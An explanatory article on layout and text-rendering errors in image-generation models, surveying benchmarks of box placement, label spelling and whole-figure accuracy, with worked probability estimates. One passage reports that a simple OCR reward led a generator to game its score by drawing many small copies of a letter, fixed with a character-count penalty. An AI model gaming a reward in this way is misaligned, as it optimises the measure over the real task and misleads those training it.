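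ControlNet accepts a whole picture as guidance, such as an edge map, a depth map or a human pose. It makes a trainable copy of the part of the network that processes the latent on the way in, feeds the guidance picture to the copy, and adds the copy's output to the frozen original through connections that also start at zero. An edge map can fix a shape much more tightly than a box can. But for the panel, someone would first have to draw all ten shapes correctly, and that drawing would already contain the exact positions and dimensions. The method makes more sense for adding shading or materials to an outline that is already exact.

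Other methods need no training. As the model generates the image, they push the attention for each object's word towards that object's box. According to *OverLayBench* (2025), these methods often treat the layout as a soft constraint, which limits how strictly they follow it.

Most tests of layout conditioning use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. If a square box of side $a$ shifts sideways by $d$, the score is

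$$\text{IoU}=\frac{a-d}{a+d}$$

A shift of 15 units would make the panel's outer circle overlap the slot beside it, yet the circle's IoU would still be 45/75, or 0.6, which seems passable.

*7Bench* (Izzo, Parolari and colleagues, 2025) tested GLIGEN and three training-free methods on 224 prompts with boxes marking where objects should go, 32 for each of seven kinds of difficulty. Each model made 16 pictures per prompt. A detector located the objects, and the layout score, computed over a range of IoU thresholds, is roughly their average IoU with the requested boxes. Scores ran from about 0.05 to about 0.5, depending on the model and the kind of prompt, and GLIGEN did best in most cases.

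Small boxes, which 7Bench defines as covering 3% to 10% of the picture, were the hardest. If the panel filled the picture, its outer circle would cover 6%, and every other shape would be below the 3% minimum, including the four holes at about 0.4% each. The methods in 7Bench all build on early versions of Stable Diffusion, though, and newer methods do better.

OverLayBench has 4,052 layouts in three levels of difficulty, and a layout counts as harder when its boxes overlap more and their descriptions are more alike. By that definition the panel's two concentric circles are an awkward pair, since one box lies inside the other and both descriptions say "circle". Aggarwal and colleagues used the same benchmark in October 2026 to test their new training set of about 500,000 pictures with crowded, overlapping objects. The table shows the average IoU and the share of object pairs in the right relationship,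 both in percent:

| Method | IoU, simple | IoU, complex | Relationships right, simple | Relationships right, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIGEN | 60.5 | 50.8 | 78.7 | 79.9 |
| CreatiLayout on FLUX | 71.2 | 54.5 | 90.9 | 86.5 |
| EliGen on Stable Diffusion 3, older training data | 66.7 | 50.5 | 88.7 | 82.2 |
| EliGen on Stable Diffusion 3, OverLay++ data | 70.4 | 57.9 | 91.1 | 85.6 |

The best method on complex layouts got about 86% of relationships right, with an average IoU of 57.9%. Even with the coordinates as input, the rough arrangement is far more reliable than the exact one. If all of the error were a sideways shift, that IoU would put the panel's 60-unit circle 16 units out of place. Some of the mismatch may come from the judge model that locates the objects, and the layouts show everyday scenes instead of line drawings.

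Better training data raised EliGen's IoU on complex layouts by more than seven points. Shorter object descriptions for each box also helped. Aggarwal and colleagues got 57.9% when they trained EliGen with short descriptions and 47.6% with long ones, probably because of the CLIP encoder's 77-token limit.

ChatGPT users can upload a rough sketch with their prompt, but a sketch is looser guidance than coordinates. OpenAI warns developers about layout-sensitive pictures, which is a good reason to measure the result.

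### A model built for engineering drawings

A model that writes coordinates should avoid the problem if its only cause is that image models work in pixels. *DrawingsDreamer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model, built by training Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on drawings of about 160,000 computer-designed parts. Each part appears in front, right and top views and in an isometric view, which shows three sides at an angle. The model writes each line or curve as a series of numbers on a scale of 256 steps. Its main tasks are to work out missing views from the ones it receives and to invent new parts. It doesn't take written descriptions of parts.

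When the model had to draw the other three views from the isometric view, 89.8% of its drawing commands were of the right type and 80.8% of its numbers were within a set tolerance. When it had to draw the isometric view from the other three, only 68.4% of its numbers were within tolerance. GPT-4o, an older general model that was given five examples, got 35.5% of the numbers right on the first task.

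A plain rectangle takes ten numbers in this notation, so if errors were independent, only about 12% of rectangles would be entirely correct. The real share is probably much higher, because the scoring compares the two sequences position by position, and one missing line can make many later numbers count as wrong.

Liu and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In the first, the model leaves out a circular hole or adds an extra slot, which they attribute to language models losing track of long, repetitive sequences. In the second, which affects flat, thin or very long parts, lengths are wrong, holes are distorted and the views don't line up, partly because of rounding. If the panel filled the model's canvas, each rounding step would be about 1.2 units, and the gap between the circle and the slot would be only three or four steps wide. A version with 7 billion parameters raised the share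 of correct numbers on the first task from 80.8% to 85.4% and made fewer mistakes with rows of holes.

A model that writes coordinates can therefore still misplace things if those coordinates are guesses. A script avoids this guesswork when a person has typed in the panel's dimensions.

The finished drawings also look more accurate than they are. On the same task, DrawingsDreamer's pictures scored 0.94 on SSIM, a visual similarity measure on which identical pictures score 1, although about a fifth of the numbers were outside the tolerance. In *DrawScore*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with 3D parts, where a misplaced hole barely changes an overall similarity score. Of 1,007 generated parts that matched the intended volume almost perfectly, 190 scored below 0.95 out of 1 when the comparison used the lines of their engineering drawings.

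## Why are labels misspelt, invented or attached to the wrong part?

When Stable Diffusion 2.1 came out in 2022, its published limitations included that it could not render legible text. The leading models now spell short printed labels correctly most of the time. In a 2025 test with English passages of mostly 10 to 50 words, GPT-4o scored 0.956 out of 1 for text accuracy. Labels can still go wrong in four ways, which have different causes:

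| Error | Example in the pump diagram | Main causes | Does a spelling score catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt word | IMPELER | The encoder hides the letters, or the generator drops, merges or deforms them | Yes |
| Missing word | No SEAL label | The word gets no space of its own, or the picture's edge cuts it off | Yes |
| Invented word | An extra VALVE label | Habits from training, or software that adds text to the prompt | Only if it counts extra text |
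| Correct word, wrong part | The line from SHAFT ends at the seal | The line is a relation between two places | No |

### Encoders that read word pieces

The text encoder receives each token of the prompt as an entry number in a fixed vocabulary. If "seal" is a single token, its number carries no information about the letters S, E, A and L. The encoder can learn the spelling only indirectly, perhaps from web pages that spell words out.

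In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022), Liu, Garrette and colleagues measured how much a text encoder retains about spelling. They froze the T5-XXL encoder, which Google's Imagen used, and trained the rest of that language model to spell words. It spelled only 66% of the most common English words correctly. About 87% of those words are single tokens for T5, so the model doesn't receive their letters separately. ByT5-XXL, which reads text byte by byte, scored 98% on the same test. Size also helped. PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters and no direct access to letters, spelled at least 99% of English words correctly at every level of frequency.

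The team then trained image models that differed only in the text encoder, and used OCR software to read 2,000 pictures of one-word signs from each. The letter-aware models raised the best accuracy from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. The gain on rare words matters most for technical labels such as IMPELLER.

The two types of model also made different kinds of errors. Models with a T5 encoder sometimes wrote a plausible but wrong form, such as "fighted" for "fought", and got at least 10% of common words wrong in all four pictures generated for each word. Generating another picture doesn't help with those words. The ByT5 models never got a common word wrong in all four pictures. They still occasionally dropped, repeated, merged or deformed letters. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to the image generator, and a new seed may well fix them.

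Human raters thought T5-XXL's pictures matched the prompt better than the byte-only encoder's on 60% of general prompts. Adding a small ByT5 encoder to T5-XXL, which increased the encoder's size by about 5%, almost eliminated this difference and kept most of the gain in spelling.

*Glyph-ByT5* (2024) describes an encoder that also carries information about the shapes of letters. The encoder is ByT5 trained further on pairs of text and glyph images, which are pictures of the drawn letters. With SDXL, it raised text accuracy from under 20% to nearly 90% on the paper's own set of design images. In other methods, a program draws the word SEAL in an ordinary font at the intended place, and the generator receives that picture as an extra input, much as ControlNet receives an edge map. The generator then doesn't have to produce the spelling itself, but someone has to choose the wording and position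 beforehand.

### Small letters in a compressed picture

Even if the text encoder passes on every letter, compression can blur the letters in the image. In Stable Diffusion, each cell of the latent, the compressed form of the image, uses four numbers to represent 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 colour values. If a capital E is eight pixels high and wide and lines up with the grid, those four numbers have to represent its three bars and the two gaps between them. A letter 24 pixels high and wide that also lines up covers nine cells, or 36 numbers.

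Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, measured this loss without generating anything. They compressed and decoded 6,000 real pictures that contained text and checked which words a text recognizer could still read exactly. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the results were:

| Compression network | Numbers per cell | Small words readable | Average over small, medium and large words |
|---|---|---|---|
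| None (resizing only) | – | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| SDXL | 4 | 31.4% | 67.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 16 | 74.9% | 89.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 16 | 83.7% | 93.1% |

Letters in the small group can be as little as five pixels across. Wu and colleagues treat the share of text each network preserves as the upper limit for an image generator that uses it. Even SDXL's network preserved 96% of large words, so compression probably isn't the reason a big label is misspelt. Resolution also matters, since FLUX.1-dev's result for small words fell to 50.7% when the pictures were only 256 pixels wide.

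Many newer models use cells of 16 by 16 pixels to save computation, so an eight-pixel letter fills only a quarter of a cell. Their developers compensate by storing more numbers per cell. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives 64 numbers per cell for its model, the same number per pixel as a model that stores 16 in each cell of 8 by 8 pixels.

Compression can preserve small text very well. In *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compressed about 3,000 document images with English letters roughly 10 pixels in size, and compared OCR readings from before and after compression. A score of 1 means the readings were identical. FLUX.1-dev, which uses 8-pixel cells, scored 0.955. Networks with 16-pixel cells scored from 0.039 to 0.962, and the best was the team's own network, which uses 128 numbers per cell. Networks with 32-pixel cells scored from 0.069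 to 0.856.

The team also credits its training data, which included photographs overlaid with computer-rendered text in letters of 5 to 20 pixels. Rendered text on plain white backgrounds didn't prepare the network for real pictures. In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues added 230,000 text-rich pictures to the training set, and the share of readable words rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%. Halving the cell width from 16 pixels to 8 helped far more. Zhang and colleagues trained on billions of images, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

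### Training with a text reader as the judge

The usual training objective does little to correct spelling. Zhang and colleagues point out that "orango" in place of "orange" hardly changes the pixel error. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for the text itself, and Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Omni*, applied it to an image model built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Training repeats three steps:

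1. The model makes 16 pictures from one prompt.
2. Two OCR programs read each picture, and the reward rises with the accuracy of the text. Other parts of the reward measure attractiveness and the match with the prompt.
3. An update makes pictures that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

To test the result, Geng and colleagues created LongText-Bench, which has 160 prompts for signs, slides, web pages and other text-heavy pictures. Its scores, where 1 is perfect, include:

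| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.956 | 0.619 |
| X-Omni | 0.900 | 0.814 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.896 | 0.878 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.607 | 0.005 |
| BAGEL | 0.373 | 0.310 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.019 | 0.006 |

GPT-4o, X-Omni, BAGEL and Janus-Pro all combine language and image generation in one system, so including a language model doesn't guarantee good lettering. X-Omni's text improved steadily during reinforcement learning, but Geng and colleagues don't report a score that isolates the effect of the OCR reward.

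An OCR reward can also train the wrong behaviour. In *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (2024), a simple OCR reward led the generator to draw many small copies of the same letter, because that raised its score. The researchers added a penalty based on the number of characters. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) describes a similar penalty for text that is too long or too short, and shows images in which training corrected misordered, wrong, missing and extra characters.

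Malformed letters are harder to penalize because OCR often reads them as intact. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, trained a reader called TextDART that finds each piece of text and marks its damaged letters. Each piece gets the reward

$$r=(1-w)\,s+w\,d$$

where $s$ measures whether the wording is right, $d$ measures whether the letters are well formed, and $w$ sets the balance. Training then applies the reward to the cells that contain that piece of text. With one reward for a whole pump diagram, a deformed SEAL could be reinforced because the other four labels were good. In the early rounds of denoising, when the text has no settled place yet, the method relies mainly on a score for the whole picture.

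This reward suits posters better than technical diagrams in one respect. The word-level reward for a word that the prompt didn't request depends only on how well formed its letters are, although the whole-picture score does penalize extra wording.

### Missing words and words nobody asked for

Crowding can cause labels to go missing. Each label needs its own patch of the latent, and if the attention for a label such as SEAL never settles on one, the word may not appear. This is an inference from how objects merge. There is better evidence that cropped training pictures cause words to be cut off at the edge. Developers often cropped these pictures to squares, which cut through signs and captions. Liu and colleagues trained on uncropped pictures to avoid this, and Imagen's spelling also improved after extra training on such pictures. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*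 still found cropped letters near the border in 2026.

Invented words have at least two sources. One is the training data. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 random pictures from the LAION collection and found that about 71 contained text. A model trained on such pictures may put writing where it usually appears, even when the prompt supplies none. Another source is prompt enhancement, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt before generation and may add a subtitle, a caption or a whole paragraph.

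*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on both errors. It tested 18 model configurations on 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese prompts that request text. Precision is the share of letters in the picture that belong to the requested text, so invented words lower it. Recall is the share of requested letters that appear, so missing words lower it. Readability is the share of letters that are well formed, whatever they spell.

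| Model | Precision | Recall | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| GLM-Image | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Precision is lower than recall for every model, so unrequested or wrong letters are a bigger problem in this test than missing ones. Liang and colleagues say that prompt enhancement lowers the text scores of GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 4.5 in particular. Tests of Baidu's ERNIE-Image-Turbo support this, as its precision was 0.61 with prompt enhancement and 0.71 without it, while recall was 0.86 in both cases. In one example with enhancement on, the model was supposed to write a short commendation on a clipboard but added the whole body of a letter.

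GPT-Image-2's low precision therefore comes mostly from extra text rather than poor spelling. An extra line may be welcome on a poster, but in the pump diagram it breaks the instruction "no other text".

The table also contains some measurement error. Qwen-Image's recall rose from 0.56 to 0.71 when ordinary OCR, which is more tolerant of malformed letters, replaced the checker that marks them.

### Length, layout and script

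The 2026 survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* calls text rendering the weakest skill of nearly all models, but that claim relies on a 2025 benchmark. How hard text is to render now depends much more on the kind of text.

Image models make more mistakes in long text than in short text. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* found that cropping, blurring and invented content got worse as passages grew longer, although its examples from GPT and Gemini models include clear and correct text. Part of the reason is that longer text has more words to get wrong. If a model writes each word correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all of five one-word labels right in about 90% of pictures, but all of 40 words right in only about 45%.

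The same arithmetic applies to separate pieces of text, each of which also needs its own position. Researchers test this with CVTG-2K, 2,000 prompts that call for several English texts in one scene. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) uses it alongside LongText-Bench and ChineseWord, a test of Chinese characters. In WeGenBench, scores varied widely on prompts with complex layouts. Out of a perfect score of 1, Seedream 4.5 scored 0.82, GPT-Image-2 0.67 and Qwen-Image 0.42. Qwen-Image-2512, a later version, scored 0.70.

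Small, dense text remains the hardest case. For English user interfaces, which pack many small words into menus and buttons, no model in WeGenBench scored above 0.55 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Working directly on pixels doesn't remove the problem, since HiDream-O1 does this and scored only 0.78 for readability over all prompts.

Western models used to have much more trouble with Chinese than with English, as GPT-4o's results on LongText-Bench show. In WeGenBench, most models did slightly better on Chinese, though Liang and colleagues suspect this is because the Chinese texts are shorter and have more standard layouts. Prompts that mix the two scripts can still cause errors. Qwen-Image scored 0.41 on these prompts, often writing one language correctly and garbling or omitting the other, while Seedream 4.5 scored 0.82.

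Neither benchmark covers Arabic, Thai or other scripts, so their results may not apply to them. In the 2022 spelling test, PaLM spelled 99% of English words correctly but only 89% of Arabic words and 63% of Thai ones.

### Correct words on the wrong parts

A label in a technical diagram can be spelt correctly and still be attached to the wrong part. In a diagram of a pump, for example, the word "shaft" in the prompt has to influence both the letters in the margin and the steel rod inside the pump, and a leader line has to join them. The basic diffusion pipeline does not record which part the line should reach. This is the same binding problem that puts a colour on the wrong object, and small parts make it worse. A pump's seal fits closely round its shaft, so a line that ends a few pixels off can point to the wrong part.

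Five labels can be paired with five parts in 120 ways, only one of which is correct. The text scores in WeGenBench don't distinguish between these pairings, because they match each string with the requested text wherever it appears in the image. Although 604 of the Chinese prompts and 184 of the English ones specify where the text belongs, these scores don't measure whether it is there. Tests of complete figures can check placement.

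Better encoders, finer compression and OCR rewards therefore do little to correct leader lines. Nano Banana Pro got 83.4% of the relations right on T2I-CoReBench. If leader lines were equally difficult and errors were independent, all five lines in the pump diagram would be right in about 40% of pictures, however well the model spelled the labels.

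## How often is a whole chart, slide or scientific figure correct?

The best image models get an entire infographic right about half the time. The share is probably much lower for scientific figures with dozens of labels. Many tests report only the accuracy of individual items or a score derived from it, so readers often have to estimate how many pictures are free of errors.

### Infographics and their data

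Infographics combine charts with text and illustrations. For *IGENBENCH*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 42,315 real infographics from sources such as the statistics site Statista and selected 600 that cover 30 chart types. A language model described each infographic's layout and extracted its data, people corrected the mistakes, and the team combined the layout and data in a prompt. One prompt describes a bubble chart of the 15 most visited websites, lists the visits to each, and requires circles sized to match.

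The team then used a language model to turn each sentence of the layout description into a yes/no question, such as whether the title has the right wording. Other questions covered whether all the data appear, whether the sizes of the shapes match the values and, where the prompt sets an order, whether the chart follows it. There are 5,259 questions, or about 8.8 per infographic. The team instructed the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to fail anything unclear or only partly right.

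Nano Banana Pro did best of the ten models tested:

| Kind of question | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data appear | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Sizes match the data | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Order is right | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Legend is right | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Title is right | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
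| **All questions (item accuracy)** | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| **All-correct rate** | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

All ten models did worse on the data than on the titles. For the website chart, Nano Banana Pro drew 16 circles instead of 15 and gave some of them the wrong colour. A proofreader will usually notice a misspelt title but can easily overlook a missing or extra data point without comparing the chart with its source.

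Ranking models by item accuracy can mislead someone who needs fully correct pictures. Seedream 4.5 met more individual requirements than GPT-Image-1.5, yet GPT-Image-1.5 produced twice as many flawless infographics because its errors were concentrated in fewer pictures. Memorization may partly explain GPT-Image-1.5's result. Tang and colleagues also tested the models on 100 infographics published after the models' release. Most models scored about the same as on the original benchmark, but GPT-Image-1.5's item accuracy fell by 23 points, possibly because its training data had included some of the benchmark's infographics.

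The models also tended to be less accurate when the prompt contained more data. Across the 600 prompts, the correlation between data length and the models' average item accuracy was −0.56. Nano Banana Pro was the least sensitive to long prompts. By chart type, the ten models averaged 0.53 on pie charts but 0.25 on bump charts, which use crossing lines to show how rankings change over time.

### From single details to a whole figure

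If a model meets each requirement with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance that a picture meets all $n$ of its requirements is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^{\,n}$$

If errors were independent, an item accuracy of 0.90 and 8.8 questions per infographic would give an all-correct rate of $0.90^{8.8}\approx 0.40$. Nano Banana Pro's all-correct rate was 49%, so its errors must cluster somewhat. Its roughly 526 failed questions affected about 306 infographics, an average of 1.7 each, whereas independent errors would have affected about 360.

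Tang and colleagues found only a weak link between different kinds of error, although one would expect errors to cluster if some prompts are harder than others, as the results for long data and unusual chart types suggest. For a given model, an infographic that failed on one kind of question was only slightly more likely to fail on another. The highest correlation between two kinds was 0.21, and most were below 0.10. This fits the modest gap between 40% and 49%.

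The more requirements a figure has, the more accurate a model must be on each one to get the whole figure right. If a model gets 99% of labels right and its errors are independent, only about 67% of its figures with 40 labels will have every label right, since $0.99^{40}\approx 0.67$.

The table shows how often every item would be correct if errors were independent. The pump diagram has five labels and 15 requirements in total.

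| Chance that each item is right | 5 items | 15 items | 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 96% |

A model would need to get about 99.7% of labels right for nine out of ten figures with 40 labels to be entirely correct. Improving from 99% to 99.7% would be hard to notice in a few sample pictures, but it would cut the share of figures with an error from about a third to about a tenth.

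### Which requirements fail in professional documents

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *BizGenEval*, tested 26 models on five kinds of document: slides, web pages, posters, charts and scientific figures. For each kind, 20 prompts test layout, 20 text, 20 knowledge and 20 attributes such as colours, icons and the number of things, for a total of 400 prompts.

The knowledge prompts leave out facts that the model must supply. One describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that detects 99% of cases but gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. The model has to draw a six-panel figure showing each step in calculating the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. The correct answer is about 1.9%.

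Every prompt comes with 20 yes/no questions, ten easy and ten hard. Easy questions are mostly about basic layout and prominent features, while hard ones require fine detail. Each set of ten gets a score that depends on the number of wrong answers, $N$:

$$\text{score}=\max(0,\;1-0.2N)$$

One error gives a score of 0.8, two give 0.6, and five give zero. A picture that is correct on half of the hard questions scores no higher on them than a blank page. Li and colleagues chose this steep penalty to separate the models more clearly.

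The rule also makes it possible to work back from a score to a minimum number of errors. It is only a minimum because errors after the fifth no longer lower the score. The best model, Nano Banana Pro, had these results, in percent:

| What the prompts test | Hard score | Easy score | Hard questions failed per picture, at least | GPT-Image-1.5, hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 72.2 | 91.2 | 1.4 | 51.6 |
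| Attributes | 65.6 | 92.2 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Text | 86.4 | 95.0 | 0.7 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge | 82.6 | 96.2 | 0.9 | 26.0 |
| Average | 76.7 | 93.7 | 1.2 | 35.9 |

Nano Banana Pro was better at text and knowledge than at attributes and layout. One layout prompt required panel labels such as "(A)" to sit strictly inside the top-left corner of each panel, and none of the three models shown for that prompt did this. A reader might forgive a misplaced panel label, but an incorrectly coloured line can make a chart wrong.

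Nano Banana Pro failed an average of at least 1.5 of the 20 questions per picture, including the easy questions. Li and colleagues don't report how often a picture passed all 20. If errors were independent and averaged 1.5 per picture, about one picture in five would pass every question. The share would be higher if errors clustered in certain pictures.

Charts and scientific figures were harder than slides. Nano Banana Pro's hard scores were 82.2 for slides, 74.2 for scientific figures and 73.0 for charts. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 40.8, 27.8 and 28.2 respectively. One chart prompt specified markers with the values 14, 13, 12, 11 and 12, and GPT-Image-1.5 labelled all of them 12.

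Success with short prompts doesn't reliably predict these results. Qwen-Image scored 0.87 on GenEval, where prompts contain one or two kinds of object, but its average hard score here was 2.8. GPT-Image-1 scored 0.84 on GenEval and 11.2 here. A score near zero means that most pictures fail at least half of the hard questions, though parts of a picture may still be right.

### Is text a strength or a weakness?

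BizGenEval makes text look like Nano Banana Pro's greatest strength. FEPBench, a benchmark of natural-science illustrations, makes text look like its greatest weakness.

*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) describes FEPBench, a benchmark built from 1,300 illustrations in Nature Portfolio journals, on subjects from materials science to medicine. The illustrations are explanatory drawings; the researchers excluded data plots and instrument images. Experts with doctorates wrote a prompt for each illustration, and a language model made a second, more structured version. The researchers then listed the elements of each original figure and marked as required those that the prompt supports. The average figure has between 41 and 68 required elements, depending on the subject and the number of panels, not counting its layout.

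A required piece of text gets the score

$$m = E\left(\tfrac12 R+\tfrac12 A\right)$$

where $E$, $R$ and $A$ are each 1 or 0. $E$ records whether the wording is exact, $R$ whether the text is readable, and $A$ whether it belongs to the right part. In the pump diagram, IMPELER would score 0, however clear the letters, and a correctly spelt SHAFT label on the seal would score 0.5. Visual elements lose half their credit for a wrong count and half for a wrong location. For relations, which include arrows, the kind of relation and its direction each count for half.

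The scores for required elements, where 1 is perfect, include:

| Model | Visual elements | Text | Relations | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.809 | 0.389 | 0.573 | 0.886 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.772 | 0.333 | 0.541 | 0.870 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.793 | 0.361 | 0.529 | 0.710 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 0.751 | 0.234 | 0.432 | 0.641 |

A label with the exact wording got only half credit if it was attached to the wrong part. GPT-Image-2's text score was 39%, so the share of its labels with the exact wording could have been anywhere from 39%, if none of those labels lost credit this way, to 78%, if all of them did. Even 78% is poor for a publishable diagram. The simplest group of figures has about 12 required pieces of text on average, and if errors were independent, all 12 would be right in about 5% of figures.

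About half of the text elements in GPT-Image-2's and Nano Banana Pro's pictures matched neither the prompt nor the original figure. Some of these may be misspelt versions of required labels, so the same error may be counted twice.

Several differences between the two benchmarks could explain why Nano Banana Pro did so much better on text in one than in the other:

| | BizGenEval, text prompts | FEPBench, required text |
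|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro's score | 86.4 hard, 95.0 easy | 33.3 |
| Prompt | 200 to 1,400 tokens, often with the exact wording in quotation marks | An expert's description of the figure |
| What the judge checks | 20 selected questions | Every required piece of text, about 12 to 22 per figure |
| Subject | Slides, web pages, posters, charts and scientific figures | Natural-science illustrations |

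The scoring rules explain only part of the gap. BizGenEval's penalty makes its scores lower than the share of questions passed. Nano Banana Pro may have passed as many as 93% of the hard text questions. On FEPBench, its share of exact wording would be 67% if every exact label had lost half its credit. That would still leave a gap of at least 26 points.

The prompts probably account for some of this. A BizGenEval prompt may give the full text of a paragraph, introduced with "reads exactly", so the model only has to copy it. FEPBench's experts wrote prompts as a user naturally would, but the list of text used for scoring comes from the original figure. A prompt could therefore mention a structure without giving the exact wording of its label. A sensible synonym would then fail, although a scientist might accept it.

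The subject matter may explain more. Posters and web pages use common words in fairly large type, while a biology figure packs rare terms and abbreviations into small spaces. Image models spell rare words less reliably, and compression distorts small letters more. Many of BizGenEval's questions are also about headings or whole paragraphs, so a picture can pass every question and still have an error in a label that no question covers.

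No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear. The practical lesson for technical writers is to quote every label exactly in the prompt. Rewriting prompts in a more structured form barely changed GPT-Image-2's overall score for required content, which was 0.663 with the free-form prompts and 0.666 with the structured ones. The rewrites were not allowed to add content, so they couldn't supply missing wording.

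### Comparison with figures drawn by people

*AIBench* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested image models on drawing the overview diagrams that machine-learning papers use to explain a method. The models worked from the text of the method sections of 300 papers from four major conferences in 2025, and had to decide what belonged in each diagram.

To check the results, Gemini 3 Flash turned each method into a graph, with components as nodes and data flows as arrows, and wrote multiple-choice questions from it. People reviewed the questions and added harder ones, for a total of 5,704, or 19 per paper. A judge model, Qwen3-VL, answered them from the diagram alone. If it couldn't find an answer, the diagram had presumably failed to show it.

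Liao and colleagues also scored the original figures from the papers. The table gives the percentage of questions that the judge answered correctly:

| Kind of question | Original figures | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-1.5 | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a component appear? | 82.7 | 87.8 | 66.2 | 23.4 |
| Are neighbouring parts connected correctly? | 58.0 | 74.8 | 50.9 | 24.8 |
| Are the stages organized correctly? | 79.6 | 82.7 | 56.0 | 52.6 |
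| Is the overall purpose clear? | 79.1 | 88.5 | 77.6 | 46.5 |

Nano Banana Pro scored higher than the human-drawn figures on all four, but this doesn't show that its diagrams were more accurate. Liao and colleagues point out that human authors often leave out components their readers will take for granted. The questions come from the text, which mentions those components, so a model that draws everything in the text has an advantage even if its diagram is cluttered.

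The published originals' score of 58% for connections also raises doubts about the judge. Researchers rarely get two-fifths of the connections in their own figures wrong, so many of these failures must come from omitted details or from the judge misreading arrows. Such misreadings would also lower the scores of generated diagrams. An all-correct rate would mean little on this benchmark, because most of the published figures would fail too.

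Connections were still Nano Banana Pro's weakest area. Other models left out whole pathways or drew data flows that led nowhere. These errors are serious in a diagram meant to explain how the parts of a method connect.

### How well the judges agree with people

The four teams compared their judge models with people in different ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

In BizGenEval, Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison, question by question. The judge and the participants gave the same answer 90.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the 9.1% disagreement is large relative to the error rate of the best model, Nano Banana Pro, which failed at least 7% of the questions. The judge may have recorded some errors that the model didn't make and missed others. Some of the disagreement may also come from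 the participants, who each answered only ten test questions.

For IGenBench, Tang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the judge and human annotators, based on average scores over samples of 25 pictures. Averaging cancels out many individual mistakes. In a separate analysis of single questions, the judge disagreed with people on 2.5% of questions about titles and 12.1% of those about whether sizes match the data. In most of the disagreements about sizes, the judge had missed an error, which suggests that Nano Banana Pro's score of 0.86 for sizes is somewhat too high.

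Small differences between judges have large effects on the all-correct rate. On a sample of 30 infographics, Nano Banana Pro's item accuracy was 0.89 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, 0.91 with GLM-4.5V and 0.92 with GPT-5 mini. With 8.8 independent questions per picture, the all-correct rates would be 36%, 44% and 48%. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed between judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was the strictest of the three towards Google's models.

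FEPBench has the most thorough human check. Three experts rated each of 1,080 generated figures using the same rules as the judges. For required content, the experts' scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with GPT-5.4's and 0.86 with Qwen3.5's. A judge that was always too harsh could have the same correlations, so FEPBench's low text scores could still be too low.

Liao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.886 between the judge and experts, but this compares whole systems, not single pictures. It appears to cover six sets of figures, one of originals and one from each of five models. With six sets, the correlation would be 0.886 if two pairs of neighbours in the ranking changed places. This supports the broad order of the systems but is weak evidence that the judge is right about a particular arrow.

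### Results for newer models

Most of these tests came out before the latest models. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report from NVIDIA, lists a BizGenEval score of 83.2 for GPT-Image-2. Its figure for Nano Banana Pro, 76.7, is the same as that model's average hard score, so 83.2 is presumably a hard score too. If so, GPT-Image-2 still failed, on average, at least 0.8 of the ten hard questions per picture.

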